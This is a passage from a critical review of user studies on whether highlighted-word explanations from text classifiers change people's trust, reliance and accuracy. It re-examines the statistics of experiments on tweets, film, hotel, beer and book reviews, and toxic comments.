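The researchers also conclude that faithful highlights harm trust in a very accurate classifier but not in a moderately accurate one. This requires the fall of 0.31 at 97% accuracy to be reliably different from the zero change at 76%, but the same rough method gives a p-value of about 0.06 for that difference. The estimate of zero is also imprecise. With about 30 people per group, the true effect at 76% could easily be a rise or a fall of 0.2. With groups of this size, a result has a good chance of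 passing the corrected threshold only if the real gap is about 0.4 points or more.

The 76% classifier differed from the other two in more than accuracy. It was a different type of model, and its faithful highlights came from flattened weights, whereas L2X chose the words for the neural networks. The different results might therefore come from the words people saw rather than from accuracy. Random highlights scored clearly below faithful ones only for the 76% classifier, but not because its random words were less faithful. Their label agreement, weighted by the number of people who saw each tweet set, was 0.67 for the 76% classifier and 0.68 for the 97% one.

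The thesis argues from the drop that if people trust an accurate classifier most when they cannot see its reasons, a company that wants trust should "optimize accuracy and suppress transparency". It also argues that, given two equally accurate classifiers, users would prefer one that discriminates against minorities and hides its reasons to a fair one that shows them. This is a reasonable worry, but the experiment did not test it. No participant compared two classifiers or saw one that discriminated. The drop is also only 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

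*It's Complicated* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022) returned to accuracy, explanations and trust three years after the 2019 study. A survey of trust experiments by Visser and colleagues lists the effect on self-reported trust in the 2022 study as "mixed", which does not support a general rule that explanations raise trust or that they lower it. That label is also too coarse to count as a replication of the fall from 3.0 to 2.7, so the 2019 figure still depends on the 30 people who saw faithful highlights and the 34 who saw none.

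### Seven people who changed to a wrong answer

The behavioural measure seemed to contradict the questionnaire. With the 97% accurate classifier, people who saw faithful highlights reported less trust than people who saw none, but they changed to a wrong answer in 36% of opportunities, compared with 6% for people who saw none.

These rates come from very few cases. A classifier that is right 97% of the time makes about one mistake in every two sets of 15 tweets, so many participants never saw one. Others had already given the same wrong answer in the first round, which left them nothing to change. The thesis includes the raw counts, and dividing them by the rates gives the number of opportunities:

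| Highlights (97% classifier) | People in group | Saw a wrong verdict | Had first answered correctly | Changed to the wrong answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 30 | 14 | 11 | 4 | 0.36 |
| Random | 32 | 17 | 12 | 2 | 0.17 |
| None | 34 | 23 | 17 | 1 | 0.06 |

The rate of 0.36 with faithful highlights comes from four people who changed their first answer, and the rate of 0.06 comes from one. If two of those four had kept their first answer, the rate with faithful highlights would have been 0.18. Papenmeier and colleagues call the difference significant, but Fisher's exact test, which suits very small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06 before any correction. The thesis also calls the difference between random highlights and no highlights significant, though it compares two people with one.

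The seven changes involved at most six different tweets. The thesis lists how many people in each group saw each of the ten tweet sets, and its counts fit only one pattern, in which six sets contained one mistake by the 97% classifier and the other four contained none. The groups also saw these six tweets in different proportions. Of the 17 people with random highlights who saw a mistake, eight saw the same one, compared with only one of the 14 people with faithful highlights. If one of the six tweets was a borderline case on which people often change their minds, it could have shifted these rates a good deal even if the highlights had no effect.

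Papenmeier and colleagues warn that these results should be treated with caution and that the numbers are too small to detect differences reliably. They describe the measure as ambiguous and highly variable, and ask for further validation. But they also list the mismatch between stated trust and behaviour among their main findings.

They suggest that differences in attention could explain the mismatch. A questionnaire makes people reflect on the system, whereas people clicking through tweets may accept a verdict without much thought, as in Langer's experiment with empty reasons. A gap between stated and demonstrated trust is plausible in general, and Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) note that several studies suggest the two may not be correlated. But this experiment did not measure attention, and its results give little evidence of such a gap.

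### What the other changes show

The thesis reports every type of change, including changes to correct answers and changes away from the classifier. Dividing counts by rates again recovers how often people agreed with the classifier before and after they saw its verdict. The second figure in each pair is the following rate:

| Classifier | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
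|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate | 74% → 81% | 76% → 79% | 77% → 82% |
| 76% accurate | 68% → 74% | 64% → 66% | 68% → 74% |
| 3% accurate | 21% → 24% | 25% → 28% | 24% → 30% |

With the 97% classifier, people followed 81% of verdicts when they saw faithful highlights and 82% when they saw none, so there is no sign that faithful highlights made people follow it more. These figures are based on hundreds of answers per group instead of a dozen opportunities. The groups started at slightly different levels of agreement, but agreement rose only two points more with faithful highlights (about 7 points compared with 5).

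Each group also had about 100 cases where the classifier was right and the person had been wrong, enough to be informative. In the thesis, people with faithful highlights adopted the correct verdict in 32 of 105 such cases, and people without highlights in 31 of 98. The paper instead gives rates of 0.32 and 0.26, but chance could easily produce that gap too. If faithful highlights were as persuasive as the 0.36 figure suggests, they should have had a visible effect in these cases as well.

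People followed the 76% classifier less often with random highlights (66%) than with faithful ones or none (74% for both), which matched the lower trust they reported in the questionnaire. Part of that gap existed before they saw any verdicts, since the random group started out agreeing with the classifier less. But people in that group also switched to the wrong answer in 12 of the 263 cases where they and the classifier had both been right, compared with 2 of 310 and 2 of 281 in the other two groups. Senseless highlights may have made people doubt verdicts they would otherwise have accepted, though a few careless participants could produce the same pattern.

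The experiment had no group that judged the tweets twice without a classifier, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed without one. Some would have, since even with the 97% classifier and no highlights, people abandoned eight correct answers that the classifier agreed with.

The counts also show that participants' first answers matched the dataset's labels only 79% of the time, even though the researchers had kept only tweets on which all the annotators agreed. Participants could not see the labels, only whether the classifier agreed with their own answers. On that basis, the 97% classifier seemed wrong about 24% of the time, the 76% classifier 33% and the 3% classifier 77%. The difference between the two better classifiers was much smaller on this measure than in accuracy, which may be why their trust scores were also close. The apparent error rate of 24% also makes the 97% classifier's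 trust score of 3.0 less surprising.

Sadeghi and colleagues argue that an explanation is unlikely to raise trust when users can easily tell whether an output is correct, but may do so when they are unsure. Most people probably feel able to judge whether a tweet is offensive. If participants were confident in their own judgment, they had little need for highlights to justify the classifier's verdict, and would have seen a disagreement as the classifier's mistake. Highlights may therefore have had less chance to raise trust in this task than in one where people depend on the system for the answer.

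Judged against the labels, the larger problem with the 97% classifier was that people relied on it too little. After seeing its verdicts, people were right 81% of the time with faithful highlights and 84% with none, while accepting every verdict would have made them right about 96% of the time. People with faithful highlights gave 79 wrong answers where the classifier was right, and seven where it was wrong and they agreed with it. The researchers' behavioural measure covered only changes to wrong verdicts, so it left out the much more common error. Some of those 79 answers may reflect a different idea of what counts as offensive, since the labels are also human opinions.

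## How often people followed a classifier of film reviews

The tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues gave participants only about 40 chances to switch from a correct answer to the best classifier's wrong one. A year later, *Transparency and trust in artificial intelligence systems* (Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner, 2020) reported an experiment with far more chances to follow a classifier's mistake. In it, 200 people each judged 50 film reviews as positive or negative, with help from a linear classifier that was right 80% of the time. About 2,000 of their 10,000 decisions were on reviews that the classifier got wrong.

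Some people saw only the classifier's verdict (the no-explanation condition). Others also saw three highlighted words, a confidence score (the probability the classifier gave to its verdict), or both. The researchers measured trust by how often people followed the classifier.

### One more correct verdict lost per person

The regression gives these effects of highlights:

| Outcome | Coefficient | p-value | Odds ratio |
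|---|---|---|---|
| Following the classifier, all reviews | −0.136 | 0.173 | 0.87 |
| Following the classifier when it was right | −0.358 | below 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Deciding correctly when the classifier was right | −0.321 | below 0.05 | 0.73 |

The last column treats each coefficient as a change in log-odds, as in a logistic regression. The odds of following are the chance of following divided by the chance of overriding. A coefficient of −0.358 multiplies these odds by e^(−0.358), or about 0.70.

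The effect in percentage points depends on how often people follow the classifier without highlights. Suppose they follow 94% of its correct verdicts, which gives odds of 0.94/0.06 = 15.7. Highlights reduce those odds to about 11, which is a following rate between 91% and 92%. From a starting point of 80%, the same coefficient would mean a larger drop, to 74%. Both calculations assume that highlights shift the odds equally for every person and every review.

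With 50 reviews and a classifier that is right on 40 of them, the drop from 94% amounts to each person overriding about one more correct verdict. Highlights hardly changed how often people followed the classifier when it was wrong, so they did not offset this small loss by helping people catch its mistakes. Overall accuracy would fall by about two percentage points.

The second and third rows of the table show the same finding, because following a correct verdict means answering correctly. They should not count as separate evidence that the highlights reduced both trust and performance. Their coefficients differ slightly, presumably because both regressions also included the reviews that the classifier got wrong, where following it means answering incorrectly.

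The overall effect of −0.136 is not significant. Its p-value of 0.173 implies a standard error of about 0.10, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.33 to +0.06. At the top of that range, highlights would raise the odds of following the classifier by only 6%. The results are therefore consistent with a moderate fall in following or no change, and if there was a rise, as designers expected, it was probably very small.

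Highlights mattered more when the classifier was right, even if people could not tell when it was. One possible reason is that people already followed nearly all the correct verdicts. Convincing highlights could win over only the few remaining doubters, while odd ones could put off many people who would otherwise have agreed. Agreement with wrong verdicts had more room to rise or fall, so the effects of highlights that exposed some errors and disguised others could have cancelled out.

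### Two reviews where highlights misled people

Schmidt and colleagues illustrate both kinds of harm with reviews from the experiment. In the first, the classifier was right, but the highlighted words looked like odd reasons for its verdict. The share of people who judged the review correctly fell from 96% without highlights to 89% with them. The verdict was the same with or without highlights, so some people seem to have rejected a correct answer because the reasons looked bad.

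It is reasonable to doubt a verdict when the reasons given for it look strange. Strange reasons were a real warning sign in the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host". But the three words that add most to a linear classifier's sum can look odd even when the total is sound, and a reader who sees only those three cannot tell how much other evidence supported the verdict.

The classifier was wrong about the second review. The highlights marked positive words but not the negation that reversed their meaning. People's accuracy fell from 85% without highlights to 76% with them, so the share who made the classifier's mistake rose from 15% to 24%.

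The group's other film-review classifiers, from 2019 and 2020, show how such an error can arise. They treated a review as an unordered collection of single words, with very common English words removed before training. Standard lists of such words usually include "not". Without that word, a classifier cannot distinguish "not good" from "good", and highlighting "good" would faithfully explain its mistake. The reader had the whole review on screen, including the negation, but the colours drew attention to the same words that had caused the error.

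The two examples are weak evidence on their own. If about 100 people judged each review with highlights and about 100 without, a standard test gives p-values of about 0.06 for the first gap and 0.11 for the second. Among 50 reviews, one or two gaps like these would appear by chance even if highlights had no effect. The examples show plausible ways for highlights to mislead people, but the evidence that highlights made people follow the classifier less often comes from the regression.

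The first example is also more typical than the second. Its seven-point drop is about three times the average drop estimated above for correct verdicts, but it is in the same direction. On wrong verdicts, the average hardly changed. With ten such reviews, a nine-point rise in one would add less than a point to the average, so the second example is compatible with highlights having no effect on the other nine.

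### When the classifier admits doubt

In *Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*, their summary of their experiment, Biessmann, Teubner and Schmidt give 65% and 98% as examples of confidence scores. They write that the classifier was often correct while showing high uncertainty, and that people who saw the uncertainty did not follow the classifier.

Overriding an uncertain verdict can be sensible even when the verdict turns out to be right. Suppose a person's own reading is right with probability *h*, the classifier's stated confidence *c* is accurate, and the two make mistakes independently. If they disagree about a review, and positive and negative reviews are equally common, the chance that the classifier is right is:

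**P(classifier right) = *c*(1 − *h*) / [*c*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *c*)*h*]**

This probability is above one half only when *c* is greater than *h*. Suppose a person who is right 78% of the time disagrees with the classifier. If the classifier's confidence is 65%, it has a 34% chance of being right, so the person should override it. If its confidence is 98%, that chance is 93%, and the person should defer to it. These figures assume that the person's errors are independent of the classifier's, but people will often get the same reviews wrong as the classifier does.

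People rejected some correct verdicts this way, but low scores also helped them reject wrong ones. Overall, according to the summary, people who received more information relied on the classifier significantly less often and made more mistakes as a result. One possible reason is that the scores understated the classifier's accuracy. If verdicts marked 65% were right 80% of the time, people who took the number at face value would override too many of them.

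The statement that people relied on the classifier "significantly less often" refers to transparency in general, which includes both highlights and confidence scores. Quoting it as a result about highlights would be a mistake, because their overall effect on how often people followed the classifier was not significant.

Biessmann and colleagues also write that people made up to six times more mistakes by following wrong verdicts than by ignoring correct ones. This must compare error rates rather than numbers of mistakes. At a following rate of 94%, a person ignores 2.4 of the 40 correct verdicts, and six times that would be about 14 mistakes on only ten wrong verdicts. The rates could be 6% for ignoring correct verdicts and 36% for following wrong ones, which would mean 2.4 and 3.6 mistakes per person. People made more mistakes by following wrong verdicts, but not nearly six times as many.

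*Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration*, by Schmidt and Biessmann, reports a related experiment from 2020, with 248 crowd workers, 50 film reviews and a linear classifier that was again right 80% of the time. One group saw only the reviews. A second also saw the classifier's prediction and three highlighted words, and a third saw those plus the confidence score. The second and third groups both agreed with the classifier more often than the first, and the increase was larger in the second group, which did not see the score. That fits the idea that people follow a classifier less when they are shown how uncertain it is.

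The researchers then split the reviews at the classifier's median uncertainty. People with assistance were more accurate than people without it on the half where the classifier was more certain, but less accurate on the other half (p = 0.018). Showing people the classifier's low confidence scores did not eliminate this problem.

People also agreed with the classifier less on the uncertain reviews when they could not see the score, and even when they could not see the verdict. Some of the apparent response to uncertainty therefore comes from those reviews being harder. Isolating the effect of the score requires comparing people who saw it with people who did not, on the same reviews.

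### A bonus that required beating the classifier

In the experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, people could earn a bonus only if they got at least 85% of the reviews right, and they knew that the classifier was less accurate than that. Accepting every verdict would have given them 40 correct answers out of 50, but they needed 43. To earn the bonus, they had to reject at least three more wrong verdicts than correct ones.

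Someone who followed 94% of the classifier's correct verdicts would get 37.6 of those 40 reviews right on average, and would have to catch more than five of its ten errors to earn the bonus. With highlights, the rate was just under 92%, so the person would have to catch more than six.

This makes the experiment a poor guide to how often people would follow such a classifier at work, where accepting its label may be easiest and nobody penalises a score of 80%. But every group had the same incentive, so the incentive alone cannot explain a difference between people who saw highlights and people who did not.

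The bonus rule could still have enlarged that difference. People who know they must reject some verdicts will look for ones to reject, and a strange highlighted word gives them a reason. Without the rule, they might have ignored the same word. An experiment could check this by paying one group for each correct answer and another only for accuracy above 85%. If highlights made people follow the classifier less often only in the second group, the rule would be the cause.

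A threshold also makes disagreeing with the classifier something of a gamble, and people differ in how willing they are to gamble. In the related experiment with 248 workers, Schmidt and Biessmann first asked participants to choose repeatedly between a guaranteed $0.25 and a lottery that could pay up to $6.25. They classed 148 people as risk-averse and 100 as risk-tolerant. Assistance raised agreement with the classifier most among the risk-averse, whose own accuracy fell. The risk-tolerant were less affected. The average effect of assistance on how often people follow a classifier may therefore depend on who takes part as well as on what they see.

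### An earlier study that hid the verdict

A year earlier, the same researchers had obtained what looks like the opposite result in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019). They tested three ways of displaying 1,024 film reviews to crowd workers: with no highlights, with three words highlighted by LIME, and with three words highlighted by a covariance method. The classifier was a logistic regression with an F1 score of 0.87. The workers never saw its predictions and did not know that a classifier was involved.

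The covariance method measures how strongly each word is associated with the classifier's predictions across many texts, then highlights the highest-scoring words in the current text. It was 53 times faster than LIME, but it can highlight a word that the classifier hardly used. For example, if "masterpiece" usually appears alongside "wonderful", and the classifier gives nearly all the weight to "wonderful", both words will still be associated with positive predictions. The study did not test whether deleting words changed the predictions, so its results don't show which method was more faithful.

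| Film reviews, 2019 | No highlights | LIME | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Seconds per review | 8.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Trust coefficient | 0.713 | 0.961 | 1.215 |

Highlights made people faster and more accurate. The reviews were 400 to 1,000 characters long, and few people can read the longer ones properly in nine seconds. Many workers were probably skimming, and the three highlighted words showed them where to look.

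The "trust coefficient" needs some unpacking. Let *H* be the person's answers, *M* the classifier's verdicts, *Y* the true labels and *t* the average time per answer. Schmidt and Biessmann divide the information that people's answers carry about the verdicts, per second, by the information that they carry about the truth, per second:

**trust coefficient = [I(*H*; *M*)/*t*] / [I(*H*; *Y*)/*t*] = I(*H*; *M*) / I(*H*; *Y*)**

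A coefficient above 1 means that people's answers agree with the classifier more than with the truth. The researchers say that the coefficient also captures how long people take to decide, but the same *t* appears in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. The coefficient also doesn't measure trust in the ordinary sense, because people can't trust or distrust a classifier without knowing that it exists.

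The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often people agreed with the classifier when it was right and when it was wrong, assuming that it was right on 87% of these reviews and that its mistakes were evenly balanced between positive and negative. When it was right, people agreed with it about 80% of the time without highlights, 87% with LIME and 92% with the covariance method. When it was wrong, they agreed about a third of the time without highlights, half the time with LIME and more than 60% of the time with the covariance method. Agreement rose more when the classifier was wrong, but people's accuracy still improved because it was wrong on so few reviews.

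The results were much weaker for a second task, in which workers sorted book descriptions into nine categories. Accuracy rose from 61.7% without highlights to 64.5% with LIME and 65.9% with the covariance method, while the trust coefficient stayed between 0.946 and 0.959. A separate experiment, run only for books, tested random highlights and found a coefficient of 0.673, but this is doubtful evidence of low trust. The paper also reports that random highlights reduced the information rate by 4.5%. If that rate refers to information about the classifier's verdicts, the two figures together would mean that people with random highlights tracked the true categories better than any other group. It is more likely that the separate experiment is not comparable with the main one.

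BHT, the Berlin university where Biessmann works, presents the group's earlier work as evidence that transparency can increase trust, and the 2020 experiment as evidence that it can do the opposite. Much of this difference comes from what each study compared the highlights with. In the 2019 study, participants could learn the classifier's prediction only through the highlights, for example by seeing "wonderful" in yellow and guessing which answer the classifier had chosen. In the 2020 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, everyone was already shown the prediction, so the highlights could add only the reasons for it.

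The experiment with 248 workers is consistent with the same explanation. It had no group that saw only the verdict, so the assisted groups received the verdict and the highlights together. They agreed with the classifier more, mainly when it was wrong. Highlights did not make people clearly better at rejecting the classifier's errors in any of the three experiments. In the 2019 study they seem to have made people worse at it, just as the coloured positive words did in the review with the overlooked negation.

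## Decision experiments: does following the classifier more lead to better decisions?

In the film-review experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, highlights made people reject a few more of the classifier's correct verdicts. With a worse classifier, people might have gained from being harder to convince. Suppose someone working alone is right in a share *h* of cases and the classifier is right in a share *p*. If the person takes the classifier's answer in a share *s* of cases, with no idea when it is right, then:

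**accuracy = (1 − *s*)·*h* + *s*·*p***

When people defer blindly to the classifier, their accuracy changes by *s*(*p* − *h*) compared with working alone, however many possible answers there are. The earlier accuracy formula also accounts for which verdicts people follow. Blind deference helps people who are worse than the classifier, harms those who are better, and hardly affects those who are about as good. An explanation that merely makes people defer more will therefore look useful in one experiment and useless or harmful in another.

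The classifier was far better than its users in one of three experiments published between 2019 and 2021, about as good in another, and worse in the third.

### Hotel reviews that people could not judge

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Half the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers wrote the other half by imagining a stay at one of 20 Chicago hotels. The classifier, a linear support vector machine that used single words as features, was right on 87% of the 320 reviews held back from its training. People without help were right 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance.

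Each condition had 80 crowd workers, who saw three practice reviews with answers and then judged 20 more. They earned 5 cents per review, plus 2 cents for each correct answer. The highlights coloured the ten words with the largest weights blue, with darker shades for larger weights. The colour did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive".

| What people saw | Correct answers |
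|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews with known answers | 69.7% |
| Verdict and highlights | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights without a verdict raised accuracy slightly but significantly, to a level between the first two rows. Lai and Tan suspect that the gain might have disappeared without the practice reviews. One of those reviews was deceptive and had many highlighted uses of "my", and a participant described looking for the same pattern afterwards.

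Adding highlights to the verdict raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but people could make the same gain by deferring to the classifier more often, without learning anything about fake reviews or the classifier's mistakes. With *h* at 0.511 and *p* at 0.87, they reach 61.9% accuracy if they take the classifier's answer about 30% of the time and guess as before otherwise, and 72.5% if they take it about 60% of the time.

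The rates at which people followed the classifier fit this account. People shown the verdict and highlights followed 78.7% of verdicts. This rate and their accuracy imply that they followed about 79% of the correct verdicts and 74% of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan found that this difference was not statistically significant. If people had deferred blindly in 60% of cases, both rates would have been close to 80%.

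Another group saw the verdict with randomly chosen words highlighted and followed it 73.4% of the time. This was significantly less often than with the real highlights, so the choice of words mattered somewhat, but significantly more often than with the verdict alone. The verdict-only group's accuracy implies that they followed the verdict about 66% of the time, if they followed right and wrong verdicts equally often. On that estimate, random highlights produced more than half of the increase in following seen with the real highlights.

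In the tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, random highlights lowered trust in the 76% classifier. The tasks may explain the difference. Most people know roughly which words make a tweet offensive, so a random word looks like a bad reason. But most don't know which words give away a fake hotel review, so they can't tell that the highlights are random.

People were also easily swayed by accuracy figures. Even when told, falsely, that the classifier was 50% accurate, they followed it more often than when given no figure. Adding that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10 reduced how often they followed it by about ten points, roughly back to the level without a figure.

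Participants did give more correct answers, and someone who can't recognise fake reviews should rely on a classifier that can. But a single sentence about accuracy helped at least as much as the highlights. The group that saw it also finished fastest, in 8.3 minutes on average, compared with about 11 minutes across the main conditions. Anyone who accepted all the classifier's verdicts would have scored 87%.

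### Teaching people what the colours mean

Highlights may have taught people little because the decisive words were hard to interpret. For example, the classifier counted "Chicago" towards "deceptive". People who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city, whereas real guests mention specific places. Highlighting "Chicago" is faithful to the classifier, but few readers would work out the reason.

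Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, therefore tried training people before the task. They ran three experiments with 480 crowd workers each, using the same reviews and a similar linear classifier that was right 86.3% of the time. Some tutorials listed rules from published research, for example that genuine reviews include more about the layout of the place. Others showed ten example reviews with the correct answer, the classifier's prediction and the words that most influenced it.

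After training, people who worked without further help were right about 60% of the time. People given any of the five tutorials were more accurate than those given no training, but the difference was significant for only two tutorials. Examples picked by an algorithm worked no better than random ones. About 90% of those who received both rules and selected examples called the tutorial useful, but they were not significantly more accurate than people given any other tutorial.

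In the second experiment, everyone had the combined tutorial, but the help they received afterwards varied. Blue highlights, which did not show which verdict each word supported, did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.67). Highlights in red for "deceptive" and green for "genuine" raised accuracy to above 70%. Adding the classifier's verdict, the rules and a statement of the classifier's accuracy brought no further significant improvement.

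The red and green highlights nearly reveal the classifier's verdict, though. In one deceptive review from the tutorial, seven of the ten coloured words are red and three are green. A reader can count colours and get the classifier's answer without understanding why "Chicago" or "my" matters. Blindly following the classifier in about 40% of cases would alone raise someone's accuracy from 60% to just over 70%. The experiment also had no group that saw only the verdict after training, so it can't show what the colours add.

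Lai and colleagues found it hopeful that 26 of the 320 people shown red and green highlights (8%) beat the classifier on their own set of 20 reviews. Only 2 of the 480 people in the first experiment had done so. But with so few reviews per person, someone who is right 72% of the time would beat a classifier that is right 86% of the time in roughly 5% to 10% of sets by luck alone, depending on how far their mistakes overlap.

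The third experiment compared highlights from two classifiers, a linear model and BERT, without showing their verdicts. BERT, a neural language model from 2018, was more accurate (right 90.9% of the time), but people did best with the linear model's highlights. They did worse with LIME's highlights for BERT, and worst with highlights from BERT's attention weights, which don't show which verdict a word supports. One likely reason is that people had to infer the verdict from the colours, and LIME only approximates what BERT does.

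Training helped with all three kinds of highlights, but people still performed far worse than either classifier. In a preliminary study with 16 students, all 12 who saw example reviews were confused about why particular words counted. One said they "can't seem to find a rhyme or reason for those words". The classifier also happened to be right about all ten examples, so the tutorials gave people no practice in spotting its mistakes.

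### Beer and book reviews, where people matched the classifier

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, object to experiments in which the AI is much better than its users. They list earlier studies, including both hotel-review papers, in which explanations improved people's decisions but the AI alone would have done better. The obvious improvement in those settings is to let the AI decide without the person. Explanations would be more valuable if they helped a person and a classifier together do better than either could alone.

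So the researchers chose tasks on which people and the classifier were about equally accurate. In two of the three tasks, people saw word highlights and judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. (The third used law-school admission questions with written explanations.) The classifier was RoBERTa, a 2019 neural language model, and the researchers used LIME to choose which words to highlight. For each review task, they selected 50 unambiguous reviews, of which the classifier got 42 (84%) right. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews.

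Each condition had about 100 crowd workers, who learned after every review whether they had been right. The comparison group saw the verdict together with a confidence score, which makes it a harder group to beat than one that sees only a verdict. Other groups also saw one of these displays:

- words that supported the verdict
- words for both "positive" and "negative", in different colours
- an adaptive display, which added the opposing words only when the classifier was less confident
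- the adaptive display again, but with phrases chosen by one of the researchers

On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the classifier's verdict and confidence score, and 88% when the display also highlighted the supporting words. The difference between the last two was not significant (p = 0.24), nor was the corresponding difference for books (p = 0.22). None of the other highlights significantly improved on the confidence score either.

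People must have had some idea of when to defer to the classifier, because blind deference could not have raised their accuracy above the classifier's own 84%, and they reached 89%. The confidence score could have given them that idea. The classifier made one mistake in its 25 most confident verdicts and seven in the other 25. Someone who accepted the confident verdicts and judged the remaining reviews with the 82% accuracy people had alone would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 out of 50 right. That is also 89%, which leaves little for the highlights to add, though the calculation assumes that the classifier's uncertain reviews were no harder than average for people.

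### More agreement with right and wrong verdicts

When the display coloured the words supporting the classifier's verdict on a beer review, people followed more of its correct verdicts and also more of its wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a pilot with a logistic regression.

Overall accuracy hardly changed because the classifier was wrong on only 8 of the 50 reviews, so a small gain in accuracy on the reviews it got right can offset a much larger loss on those it got wrong.

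The researchers conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness". That conclusion is too general for the book reviews. When the classifier misjudged a book review, people who saw the supporting words were five percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score, so they followed fewer wrong verdicts. Each person saw eight wrong verdicts, so the difference is less than half a review per person.

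Bansal and colleagues suggest that the classifier's mistakes on book reviews were easier to see. Most people working alone got the reviews it misjudged right, and the feedback after each answer would have confirmed that the classifier was wrong. One participant reported giving up on its advice after two wrong answers. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the classifier, compared with 23% of those who judged beer reviews.

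Showing words for both sides made people agree less with low-confidence verdicts, as the researchers had hoped, but it did not make them more accurate overall. The classifier was right on 18 of its 25 less confident verdicts, so people who become more doubtful about all 25 will reject more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

Participants' opinions of the displays were again a poor guide to their accuracy. On beer reviews, 70% of people called the classifier's help useful when a researcher had chosen the phrases, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. On books, the figures were 65% and 49%. People who saw the researcher's phrases were not significantly more accurate on either beer or books than people who saw LIME's words in the same adaptive display.

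### Toxic comments that the classifier often got wrong

Carton and colleagues went further and gave people a classifier that was less accurate than they were. They wanted to know whether highlights help people overturn a classifier's mistakes, so they needed one that made many. They argue that when a classifier is more accurate than its users, an explanation can raise users' accuracy just by persuading them to follow the classifier.

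Participants read 48 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and guessed what share of a panel of 54 other crowd workers had called each one toxic. They chose from four ranges: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. On ordinary comments, the classifier, a recurrent neural network, picked the right range 86% of the time. The researchers selected comments so that it would be right on only half, but the new panel disagreed with some of the earlier labels, which lowered the classifier's accuracy to 37.5%. In the instructions, the researchers warned participants that the classifier was "not entirely reliable".

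They ran the experiment in August 2018 with 80 people in each of six conditions:

| Display | Accuracy | Agreement with classifier | Toxic comments missed | False alarms | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.544 | 0.432 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.2 |
| Highlights, no verdict | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.8 |
| Verdict only | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.9 |
| Verdict and full highlights | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 10.0 |
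| Verdict and partial highlights | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.7 |
| Verdict and keyword highlights | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.9 |

Showing people the classifier's verdict raised their agreement with it by ten points, the increase expected if they replaced their own answer with the classifier's in about 18% of cases. The formula predicts that this much switching would lower accuracy by three points. Accuracy fell by two points, which is not statistically significant.

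Adding highlights to the verdict barely changed agreement (0.535 without, 0.533 with) or accuracy (0.525 without, 0.524 with). Carton and colleagues chose a group size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so they probably would have detected a large effect but could easily have missed one of two or three points in either direction.

Overall agreement stayed flat because two opposite changes offset each other. With highlights, people agreed with the classifier less often when it called a comment toxic and more often when it called one harmless. They could look at a highlighted insult and decide that it wasn't so bad, but comments the classifier called harmless usually had no highlighted words for them to dispute.

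### Missed toxicity and saved seconds

Highlights affected errors most clearly when people saw no verdict. With highlights, people missed 35.3% of toxic comments, up from 27.6% without them (p = 0.004), but raised false alarms on only 13.3% of harmless comments, down from 17.9% (p = 0.034). The researchers think people concentrated on the coloured text and overlooked toxicity elsewhere in the comment.

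How bad this is depends on the mix of comments. The experiment used equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones, but about 90% of the comments in the full collection were harmless. The experiment also used unusually difficult comments, so the real error rates would differ. If the same rates held for 1,000 ordinary comments, highlights would lead people to miss about 8 more toxic ones and wrongly flag about 41 fewer harmless ones. A site that mainly wants to protect users from abuse might still decide against highlights.

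When people also saw the verdict, highlights shifted both error rates in the same directions, but not significantly. The verdict alone had already shifted both rates partway in those directions.

The partial highlights tested whether a single toxic passage is enough evidence for people. Participants who saw them missed more toxic comments, and raised fewer false alarms, than any other group. One would expect this if people read only the coloured part, though the differences from full highlights could be due to chance.

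The keyword display, which took its words from a separate logistic regression, did about as well as the full highlights. Carton and colleagues note that they did not pick comments on which the displays differed, so the comparison is a weak test of whether faithfulness matters. Both methods will often colour the same insults, and all three displays would have coloured little or nothing in the roughly half of comments that the classifier labelled harmless.

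Adding full highlights to the verdict cut the time people spent per comment from 11.9 seconds to 10.0 (p = 0.032), but people who saw neither took 10.2 seconds. The verdict alone had slowed people down, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and highlights removed the delay. Compared with reading the comment unaided, having both the verdict and full highlights saved almost no time and did not make people more accurate.

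Some participants in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues also said they used highlights to skim. Among those who mentioned using the highlights, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said they read faster that way. Skimming could explain both the time saved on toxic comments and the additional toxic comments missed.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Classifier alone | People alone | Verdict, no highlights | Verdict and highlights |
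|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan, hotel reviews | 87% | 51% | 62% | 73% |
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews (both verdict groups also saw confidence) | 84% | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Carton and colleagues, toxic comments | 38% | 54% | 53% | 52% |

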